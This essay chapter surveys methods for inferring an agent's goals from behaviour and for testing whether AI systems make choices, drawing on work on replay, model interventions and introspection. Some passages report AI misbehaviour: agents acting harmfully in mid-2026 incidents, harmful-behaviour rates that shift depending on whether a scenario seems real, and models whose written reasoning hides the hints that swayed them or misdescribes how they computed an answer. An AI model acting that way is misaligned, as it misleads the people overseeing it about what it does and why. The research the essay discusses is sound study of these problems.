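In a devaluation test, the experimenter already suspects that the rat presses the lever for pellets. But someone watching an unfamiliar animal or robot may have no idea what it wants, or whether it wants anything. Since about 2000, computer scientists have developed methods for calculating goals from behaviour, several of which are based on Dennett's intentional stance. They have also proved some limits on what these methods can achieve.

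### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to describe a system. An observer can describe it as a device, with a rule that links what it does to what it has sensed and done so far, or as an agent, by naming a goal and assuming that the system usually does whatever serves that goal best. She then works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each description. If she thought the two descriptions equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the odds that the system is an agent are the probability under the agent description divided by the probability under the device description.

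Suppose a robot makes eight moves on a grid, each up, down, left or right, and every one is the best move for reaching a particular cell. The observer's device hypothesis is that all four moves are equally likely at each step, which gives these eight moves a probability of (1/4)<sup>8</sup>, or 1 in 65,536. Her agent hypothesis is that the robot is heading for one of 16 cells and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time. She didn't know the goal in advance, so she divides by 16 and gets a probability of 0.9<sup>8</sup>/16, or about 0.027, ignoring any small contribution from the other 15 cells. The moves are about 1,760 times more probable under the agent hypothesis. If she first thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the robot is an agent.

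But random movement is a weak baseline. A device could also follow the rule "always move towards this cell", which gives 16 possible rules, one for each cell. If the device also follows its rule 90 per cent of the time, the comparison changes.

| What the observer counts as a device | Probability of the eight moves | Agent-to-device ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves only | 0.000015 | 1,760 |
| Random moves or one of the 16 rules, with even odds | 0.013 | 2 |
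| The 16 rules only | 0.027 | 1 |
| A million equally likely rules, only one of which fits | 0.0000004 | 62,500 |

The robot makes the same moves in every row. Only the observer's prior probabilities differ, meaning what she thought likely before she watched it.

Orseau and his co-authors tried the method on a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices could respond only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them. The method classified a system that ran in circles or followed the walls as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. A system that moved at random had a 92 per cent probability of being a device after 100 moves. Another system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted this path far better than the agent description if agents were assumed never to change their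 goals, but allowing occasional changes reversed this result.

Counting more things as devices can also limit what the observer learns. A program that contains a goal and a method of planning is itself a rule linking inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device if she includes every possible program. The agent description then has only a fixed advantage, however long she watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would increase the penalty for describing a planner as a device. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

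### Opposite goals, same behaviour

An observer who is sure that a system has a goal may still be unable to tell which one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it.

More than one set of rewards can always explain the same behaviour. Suppose a woman gets 10 points for reaching work. In another scheme, she also gets 5 points for reaching the church and loses 5 when she leaves it. Every route to work earns 10 points under both schemes, so she would behave the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that such adjustments remain possible even if the observer knows how the agent makes decisions and what its actions lead to.

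This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because both schemes rank her routes in the same order. The problem is worse if the observer doesn't know her circumstances. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after or no usable transport.

The greatest difficulty comes when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a "planner", which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including any biases. They prove that every possible goal fits every possible behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner. Three extreme readings fit whatever the woman does:

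- Her goal is to do exactly what she does on each occasion, and she achieves it perfectly.
- Her goal is to avoid doing exactly those things, and she always makes the worst possible choice.
- She has no goal, and would do the same things whatever she wanted.

Her mornings fit the explanation the neighbour would give, that she wants to be at work on time and sometimes misjudges the walk, but they also fit the theory that she wants to be late and usually fails.

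Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her goals might misreport them too.

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because the three extreme readings add almost nothing to a bare description of what the woman does, so hardly any reading could be simpler. The theory that she is hopeless at being late is also about as simple as the neighbour's, since it only reverses the goal and the planner. The neighbour's theory is probably more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to separate her mistakes from her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples rather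 than a proof. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

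This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give the woman what she wants, but less of one for someone who wants to know whether she responds to her circumstances. Every reading implies that she would go round by the station if the bridge were shut, because that is part of the behaviour it has to fit. The readings differ on whether this detour serves a goal of hers.

### Reversing the controls

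The observer couldn't tell from the eight moves whether the robot wanted to reach a cell or was following the rule "always move towards this cell". She could try swapping the robot's controls, so that "left" moves it right and "up" moves it down. If its rule only links the cell's direction to a command, it will keep giving the old commands and move away. If it wants to reach the cell and finds out about the change, it will reverse its commands.

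*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. In one example, a mouse stands on an icy square with a square on either side. The cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right and a 10 per cent chance of being on the left. Because of the ice, the mouse ends up on the side it steps towards only 75 per cent of the time. If it steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If the ice were so bad that the mouse slipped the wrong way three times out of four, stepping right would give it only a 30 per cent chance. A mouse that wanted the cheese and had learned about the ice would then step left, while one that simply followed the smell of cheese would still step right.

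Kenton and his co-authors object that Orseau's method could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The method considers only what a system actually does, so it doesn't take into account that the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Whether Kenton and his co-authors count a thermostat as an agent depends on what the observer includes in the system. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and make the room colder. So the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. Kenton's paper treats programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different program, but the finished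 program generally can't adapt. As with the body steered from Mars, the goal that explains a movement may belong partly to something outside the thing that moves.

The criterion resembles contingency degradation, in which an experimenter makes a rat's lever-pressing useless, and it has a similar weakness. A mouse that keeps stepping right may not have noticed that the ice is worse, so the experimenter has to give it enough trials to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to the criterion. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents choose the best available way to pursue their goals, and behaviour alone can't establish that. Without this assumption, a mouse that adapts to the ice and still gets the cheese might be trying to avoid the cheese but consistently choosing the wrong actions.

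### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton's definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success, imagine an agent that reaches that level on average but is otherwise as random as possible.
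3. Find which of these imaginary agents best predicts the real behaviour.
4. Subtract how well random guessing would have predicted it.

Suppose a mouse can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

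A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but it scores zero for the goal of getting the cheese, because it gets the cheese only half the time. The score can therefore distinguish a fixed pattern from the pursuit of a particular goal, which counting repetitions cannot do. But the same mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. If the observer counts a system's own actions as its goals, any deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and his co-authors therefore recommend measuring goals in terms of something other than the actions.

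A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for getting it, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the result is good or bad. The measure could easily be changed to give such a mouse a negative score.

The score also can't always separate ends from means. Suppose the woman's route affects whether she is on time only by changing when she reaches the office door. MacDermott and his co-authors prove that she must then appear at least as goal-directed towards reaching the door at particular times as towards being on time. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome, but can't tell from the score which of the two she cares about for its own sake.

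A low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong goal to measure. MacDermott and colleagues accept that failing to find evidence of goals is not evidence that a system has none. They also say that their measure requires both a record of behaviour and a way to test how other behaviours would turn out in the same environment.

### Many readings of one system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that an observer could consistently treat every system as a rational agent. The observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system, including false beliefs, as long as the system's behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal if those beliefs were true.

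If a system's past inputs and outputs determine what it does next, an observer can always say the system believes it will fail for ever unless it acts exactly as it does. She can say a machine that tosses coins believes that nothing it does will make any difference. These readings are useless for prediction because she must know the behaviour before she can construct them. But most systems also have many other readings, which may differ greatly from one another.

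The same paper shows that if a goal and a set of beliefs make one way of behaving better than every alternative, that behaviour must be deterministic. If tossing a coin to choose between left and right were the best thing to do, always going left would be just as good, so the coin toss would not be the only best option. Conversely, every deterministic behaviour is the only best one for some goal and set of beliefs. This fits Balaguer's account of torn decisions, in which chance settles a choice only when the person's reasons leave options tied.

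Agents with limited memory are an exception. Imagine a driver who has to take the second exit from a motorway but can never remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he has a one in four chance of taking the right one. Random behaviour is therefore the best way for him to reach his goal.

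Beliefs can be as hard to read as goals. Suppose the woman has emailed a colleague and thinks it 90 per cent likely that he has read the message. If he has, he is on his way to the station; otherwise, he is still at home. She has time for one phone call and only wants him to get the message. She should call his home, because a call to the station would reach him only if he already knew. Someone who inferred her beliefs from the number she dialled would conclude that she thought he was at home, when she thought he was probably on his way to the station. McGregor and his co-authors show that reasoning like hers is generally correct for an agent that needs to succeed only once.

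The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether a method like Orseau's can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle. Its theorem shows that "it behaves as if it had some goal" doesn't rule anything out. But Orseau's method also compares how well a goal and a rival description predict behaviour, and the theorem doesn't show that this comparison is pointless. McGregor and colleagues admit that they don't yet have a way to say which interpretations are better.

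### In the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system.

One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without any cheese. If the mouse wanders, it may be looking for cheese, or it may have no interest in it. Every possible behaviour scores zero on MacDermott's measure, so they argue that all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. A better conclusion is that this grid can't test for an interest in cheese, and the experimenter should add some.

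Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, to eat it or to keep it from another mouse. An experimenter can test these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese or delaying access to it, but there will always be further distinctions to draw. No experiment will therefore specify a goal completely, but this doesn't show that the goal is only in the observer's mind, since goals may themselves be unspecific. The woman can want to get to work without caring which door she uses.

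Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become too long to finish. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can use these measures in a busy environment, but a quantity can be objective even if it is too difficult to calculate.

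Looking inside a system does not necessarily avoid these problems, because systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard tried to demonstrate this by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to identify each network's task from the numbers stored in the network, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no internal trace, because a different method might have found one. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had some success using the changing activity inside language models. Their program could distinguish models trained with feedback on only one or ten fragments of each text from models trained with feedback on every fragment. However, they treat sparse feedback as a stand-in for having goals, and the two are probably not the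 same.

Internal evidence is more useful when it helps separate goals from beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate mazes, some of which had a door that needed a key. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked the key up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether the model was drawn to keys or mistakenly treated this one as necessary. In ordinary mazes, the researchers used the model's internal activity to recover a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted this map. An observer can use such a map to ask whether a wrong move made sense given a mistaken belief.

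*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the argument from goals to agency. It argues that an observer has to make several arbitrary decisions before she can call anything an agent, such as where the system ends and its surroundings begin. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, and reserves agency for the highest class. But an observer still has to decide where the system ends before she can say what information enters it.

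Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for goals in how a system regulates itself. They cite the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, because warmth usually means oxygen is about to run out. If warmth stops predicting a loss of oxygen, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. The link between warmth and oxygen doesn't depend on an observer. But evolution changes the response over generations, so by Kenton's criterion the agent might be the evolving population rather than the single bacterium, much as the agent in the thermostat example was the thermostat together with its designers.

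### What could count against a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that attributions of goals depend on assumptions, but such attributions can still be falsified. A train's speed also depends on a choice of what to measure it against, so a passenger and someone on the platform can measure it differently. Once they agree to measure it relative to the track, they can test the claim that the train is doing 100 kilometres an hour and may find it false. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and nobody has such rules for goals.

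Suppose the observer predicts, before the robot moves again, that it is heading for a particular cell and will make the correct move 90 per cent of the time. If she is right, it will make four or fewer correct moves out of the next eight only about once in 200 attempts, so that result would be strong evidence against her prediction. She could defend the prediction by saying that the robot had changed its goal, as Orseau's method allows, but she would then have to name the new goal and make another prediction.

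An observer can also test many of her assumptions separately, as astronomers could look for Vulcan. A researcher can find out whether someone who stays at home has children to look after, and an experimenter can check whether a mouse is able to smell cheese. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design new environments and the agent sees its whole environment, always pursues its goal in the best possible way, and does so equally well in the new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. The assumptions hardly hold for people either, so the observer will usually have to settle for a goal that predicts a person's behaviour well, with some allowance for mistakes.

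Observing a system's behaviour can't rule out two claims about it. One is that it has some goal, since McGregor and his co-authors proved that every system can be read that way. The other is that it wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always fails. For a simple program, the second may not be a real alternative, because choosing the option with the highest score is the same as reversing the sign of every score and choosing the lowest. For the woman it seems to be a real alternative, since she presumably either minds being late or doesn't. The neighbour can reasonably assume that she does, but he held that assumption before he started watching her.

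## Testing for choice in AI systems

An engineer can return a program to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a wasp or a commuter. She can save everything the program has stored, run it, restore the saved copy and run it again. She can also change only one item in the copy, or look inside the program to see how it produced a particular output.

Most of the AI systems whose choices people argue about run on language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A separate step then picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

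Suppose the text so far is "She turned right at the", and the model gives "church" a probability of 60 per cent, "bridge" 30 and "station" 10. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "church" if the number is below 0.6, "bridge" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "station" if it is higher. A setting called the temperature adjusts these probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "church" to 78 per cent and cuts "station" to 2. At zero the program always writes the most probable token, so it needs no draw.

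The draws usually come from a pseudorandom generator, so with the same model, text, settings and seed, the output should be identical every time.

### Why the same question gets different answers

In practice the output often varies, even at a temperature of zero. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because it would round each sum down to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 100.8, which it would round to 101.

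A company that offers a model to the public processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the model's numbers are added, which can slightly change the results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

He and colleagues asked Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

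Rounding can matter more when a model reasons at length before answering. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that changing the batch size or the processors could shift one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

Someone who asks a public chatbot the same question twice and gets two different answers learns very little about choice. The difference may come from random sampling or from how many other people were using the service at the time.

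### What exact replay establishes

Van Inwagen imagined God replaying Alice's decision, and an engineer can actually do this with a program. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and a web browser, has to decide whether to tell a customer an awkward truth. The engineer saves the agent's complete state, including the random seed and all the outside input it will receive, then runs it 1,000 times from that state, and the agent tells the truth every time.

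By themselves, 1,000 identical runs show only that the chance of a different result is probably below 0.3 per cent. But the engineer can also read the program and check that each step follows from the one before. Together, the runs and the program are nearly conclusive evidence that the agent is deterministic, apart from rare hardware faults, and nobody has comparable evidence about a human decision.

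Suppose she uses a new seed for each run, and the agent tells the truth about half the time. Each answer is still determined, because she can reuse any seed and get the same answer again. If she replaces the generator with a device that measures radioactive decay, like the woman's chip, the answers become undetermined, but the agent's goals, if it has any, stay the same.

An incompatibilist can conclude that the agent with the fixed seed did not choose freely, which is more than she can establish about any person. She can't conclude that the agent with the radioactive device chose freely, because its answers may be due to luck. List would not accept that even the fixed-seed agent lacked free choice, because at his level of description an agent that "has an awkward truth to tell and wants to keep the customer" could still tell it or not.

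Exact replay also doesn't show whether goals control the behaviour. Given the same inputs, a program that always prints the same sentence would give identical results in every run, and so would a chess program that adapts to its opponent's moves.

### Changing one reason at a time

Replay is more useful as a baseline for other experiments. Suppose an AI agent plans the woman's walk to work and recommends the bridge. The engineer restores its state and replaces one line of the local news with a report that the bridge is shut. If the agent then recommends going round by the station, only that line can have made the difference. An experimenter who devalues a rat's food has to compare that rat with others, which are never quite the same.

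One pair of runs is not enough if the agent draws its words at random. The new line changes the probabilities, so the same draw may produce a different word by chance. The engineer should run both versions with a few hundred seeds and compare how often each recommends the bridge.

She also needs a version with a change that gives the agent no reason to act differently, such as an extra space or a synonym. If this changes the recommendation as often as closing the bridge does, the agent is not responding to the closure as a reason. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues altered only the layout of the examples they gave to language models, and in one case the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 changed by as much as 76 percentage points. The models of 2026 are far stronger, but the check is still worth making.

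Engineers can also intervene inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal activity that represented Texas with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

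This comes close to directly testing the first of List's two counterfactuals for causal control, that the action would not have happened without the mental state. Here the state represented something the model had not yet written, and removing it changed what the model wrote. But the goal was very small, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

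### Verschure's six capacities

In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure (2026) sets a much more demanding standard. He regards free will as a set of six abilities that evolved because animals had to deal with other animals whose intentions they could not see. He accepts determinism and thinks a machine could in principle have all six, each to a greater or lesser degree.

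Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates them with someone who finds a wallet while rushing to work.

| Capacity | The person who finds the wallet | Verschure's view of present AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the absent owner's worry | Shallow, because training fixes how the system represents the world |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs of her own, such as getting to work on time | Missing, because people supply the objectives |
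| Leeway | Thinks of several things she could do, including new ones | Missing, because the options come from human text and random draws |
| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and restrains herself | Missing, because the system conforms to norms it cannot revise |
| Diachronic integrity | Acts on a long-standing commitment to honesty | Approximated by longer memory, without lasting commitments |
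| Experiential ownership | Recognises the decision as hers | Missing, because nothing compares intention, action and outcome with a model of itself |

Verschure objects to treating the random draw as leeway, the ability to do otherwise. A higher temperature makes a model's output more varied, but he calls this variety luck. In his theory, an agent generates options by searching its memory deterministically and then evaluates them. His ideal agent would therefore make the same decision in every exact replay, and he would still call it free.

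### What Verschure has tested and what he proposes

In a companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), Verschure proposes a set of tests called the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA). The tester starts by assuming that the system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. She then disturbs the internal process that is supposed to provide each capacity, and checks whether that process changes as predicted and whether the behaviour then changes too. Verschure counts good behaviour without the predicted internal change as mimicry.

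The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always follows a certain rule. The system may weigh the rule against other priorities, or a filter may block any output that breaks the rule. The system's behaviour could be the same either way. A tester with full access could switch off the suspected filter and see whether the system still followed the rule.

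Companies rarely give outsiders that kind of access. Without it, a tester can only vary the situations she puts to the system, and Verschure accepts that this gives less certain results. If the tester can't observe the process well enough, the verdict is "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a failure.

So far, ESRA is mostly a plan. Verschure reports that nobody has run the full set of tests on any system or built an agent to his specification. His profiles of a typical person and of an AI system with built-in safeguards are predictions, and he calls his verdict on present AI a diagnosis rather than a benchmark result. There is evidence for the older theory of the brain he builds on, and he counts more than 370 studies derived from it, including work with robots and a method of stroke rehabilitation. These studies may support the older theory as an account of learning and control,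 but they don't show that free will requires the six capacities or that ESRA can detect them.

The nearest thing to a test is his analysis of mid-2026 incidents in which AI agents behaved harmfully. According to Science X, he applied the framework to two incidents and found that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities. He had no access to the systems' internal processes.

When the scenario was clearly real, rates of harmful behaviour fell from between 31 and 82 per cent to tens of per cent, and malicious uploads stopped altogether. Verschure infers that the systems were conforming to the frame they had been given and had no norm of their own. But a system with its own norms could also behave differently when people might really get hurt, just as a person with norms might rob banks in a video game but not in real life. The harmful behaviour that remained in the realistic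 scenarios is better evidence for his view.

Verschure plans a fairer test through a project called ADA-Collab, which is building an AI agent with needs that it has to regulate and will compare it with one whose rules come from outside. He predicts that the second agent will follow norms equally well in simple tasks but will fail on three of the six capacities, namely drive, leeway and ownership. He says his theory is wrong if that agent fails on none of the six or on all of them.

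This is the kind of commitment Popper asked for, but part of the prediction is true by definition, because Verschure says that any agent pursuing a supplied reward fails on drive, however well it adapts. The risky part is that the second agent will fall further behind as social situations become more complicated.

### Do any present systems qualify?

List concludes that some AI systems may have free will, although he doesn't try to settle whether any current one does. He applies the same three conditions to machines as to people. He argues that mindless parts don't disqualify a machine, because people are made of mindless cells. The free agent would be the whole AI system, not the computer it runs on, just as the person, rather than her brain, makes choices.

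List also answers the objection that language models only reproduce statistical patterns. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained to predict text may need something like accurate beliefs to predict it well. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that tracked places and dates. This work makes it more plausible that language models have something like beliefs, but it provides less support for the idea that they have desires.

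His opponents reject different parts of the argument. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that present systems meet his first condition. They argue that these systems work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives and so do not show true goal-directed behaviour. But a system can pursue a fixed objective flexibly. A chess program's objective is always to win, yet it changes its plan when its opponent makes an unexpected move. Formosa and colleagues therefore need a further reason to think that goals supplied by a programmer are not real goals.

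Noble and Noble argue in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* that intelligence is not enough for responsible agency, because books, databases and algorithms can all provide intelligence without being responsible for anything. List could agree, since his conditions concern agency and control, not intelligence. He also says only that people often consider free will a precondition for responsibility, so a system could have free will in his sense and still not be responsible for what it does.

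List and Verschure both allow that a deterministic machine could have free will. List treats his three conditions as sufficient, but Verschure also requires goals that arise from the system's own needs. Since people supply the goals of current AI systems, Verschure regards those systems as extensions of human agency.

### Whose goals are they?

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book the cheapest train to Edinburgh. When the first train sells out, the agent looks for another. The agent responds to reasons, but the wish to save money is the user's, just as the goals revealed by the behaviour of the body steered from Mars were its operator's.

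An office assistant who books the train for his boss is also pursuing someone else's goal, but most people would say he chooses to do it. Verschure could point out that the assistant has needs of his own, such as earning a living, which give him a reason to do the job or refuse it. On Verschure's account, a language model has no comparable needs.

A goal's origin can't be the whole test, though. Evolution made people hungry, and their parents taught them many of their values. List argues that if free will required control over everything that shaped a person's character, nobody would have it. Verschure's own planned agent will get its needs from its engineers. He acknowledges part of this problem, noting that engineers install and shape the reasons of artificial systems every day, so Pereboom's case of designed reasoning is no longer only a thought experiment. A manipulated agent could pass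 ESRA, because the tests examine how an agent uses its norms, not how it acquired them.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over what it does, regardless of where its goals came from. If one agent builds another and gives up all authority over it, the second is autonomous from its first step, even though its maker chose its goals. By this standard, the booking agent is not autonomous while the user can still stop it.

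The criterion is a poor test of choice, although an observer can often check it by finding out who is entitled to give the system orders. If the last person with authority over the booking agent gave up that authority, the agent would become autonomous without any change in how it made decisions. And a soldier under his officers' authority may still choose whether to obey.

The engineer could check where the agent's goal comes from by deleting the user's instruction from the saved state and running the agent again. If the agent stops looking for cheap trains, that goal depended on the user. An aim that the agent pursues whatever its users ask for is part of the system, though it may be there because the developer wanted it.

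### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Asking a system why it did something would be simpler, but its answer may not describe what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked it how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

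Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They looked at cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, very probably because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

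A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it calculates the next. Verschure therefore goes too far in concluding that such reasoning is a report for human readers and not the state that produced the action. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested for this effect in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. An engineer can check a particular decision the same way, by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there.

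People's explanations are unreliable too. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most failed to notice, and many gave reasons for preferring it. They had still chosen a face, so a false explanation doesn't show that no choice was made.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey ran a similar test on Claude models. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he also planted a representation of that word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

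This is some evidence against Verschure's claim that current systems cannot compare what they intended with what they did, since the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. But the ability is unreliable. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time. And when a model accepted "bread" as its own word, it claimed an intention that Lindsey had put there.
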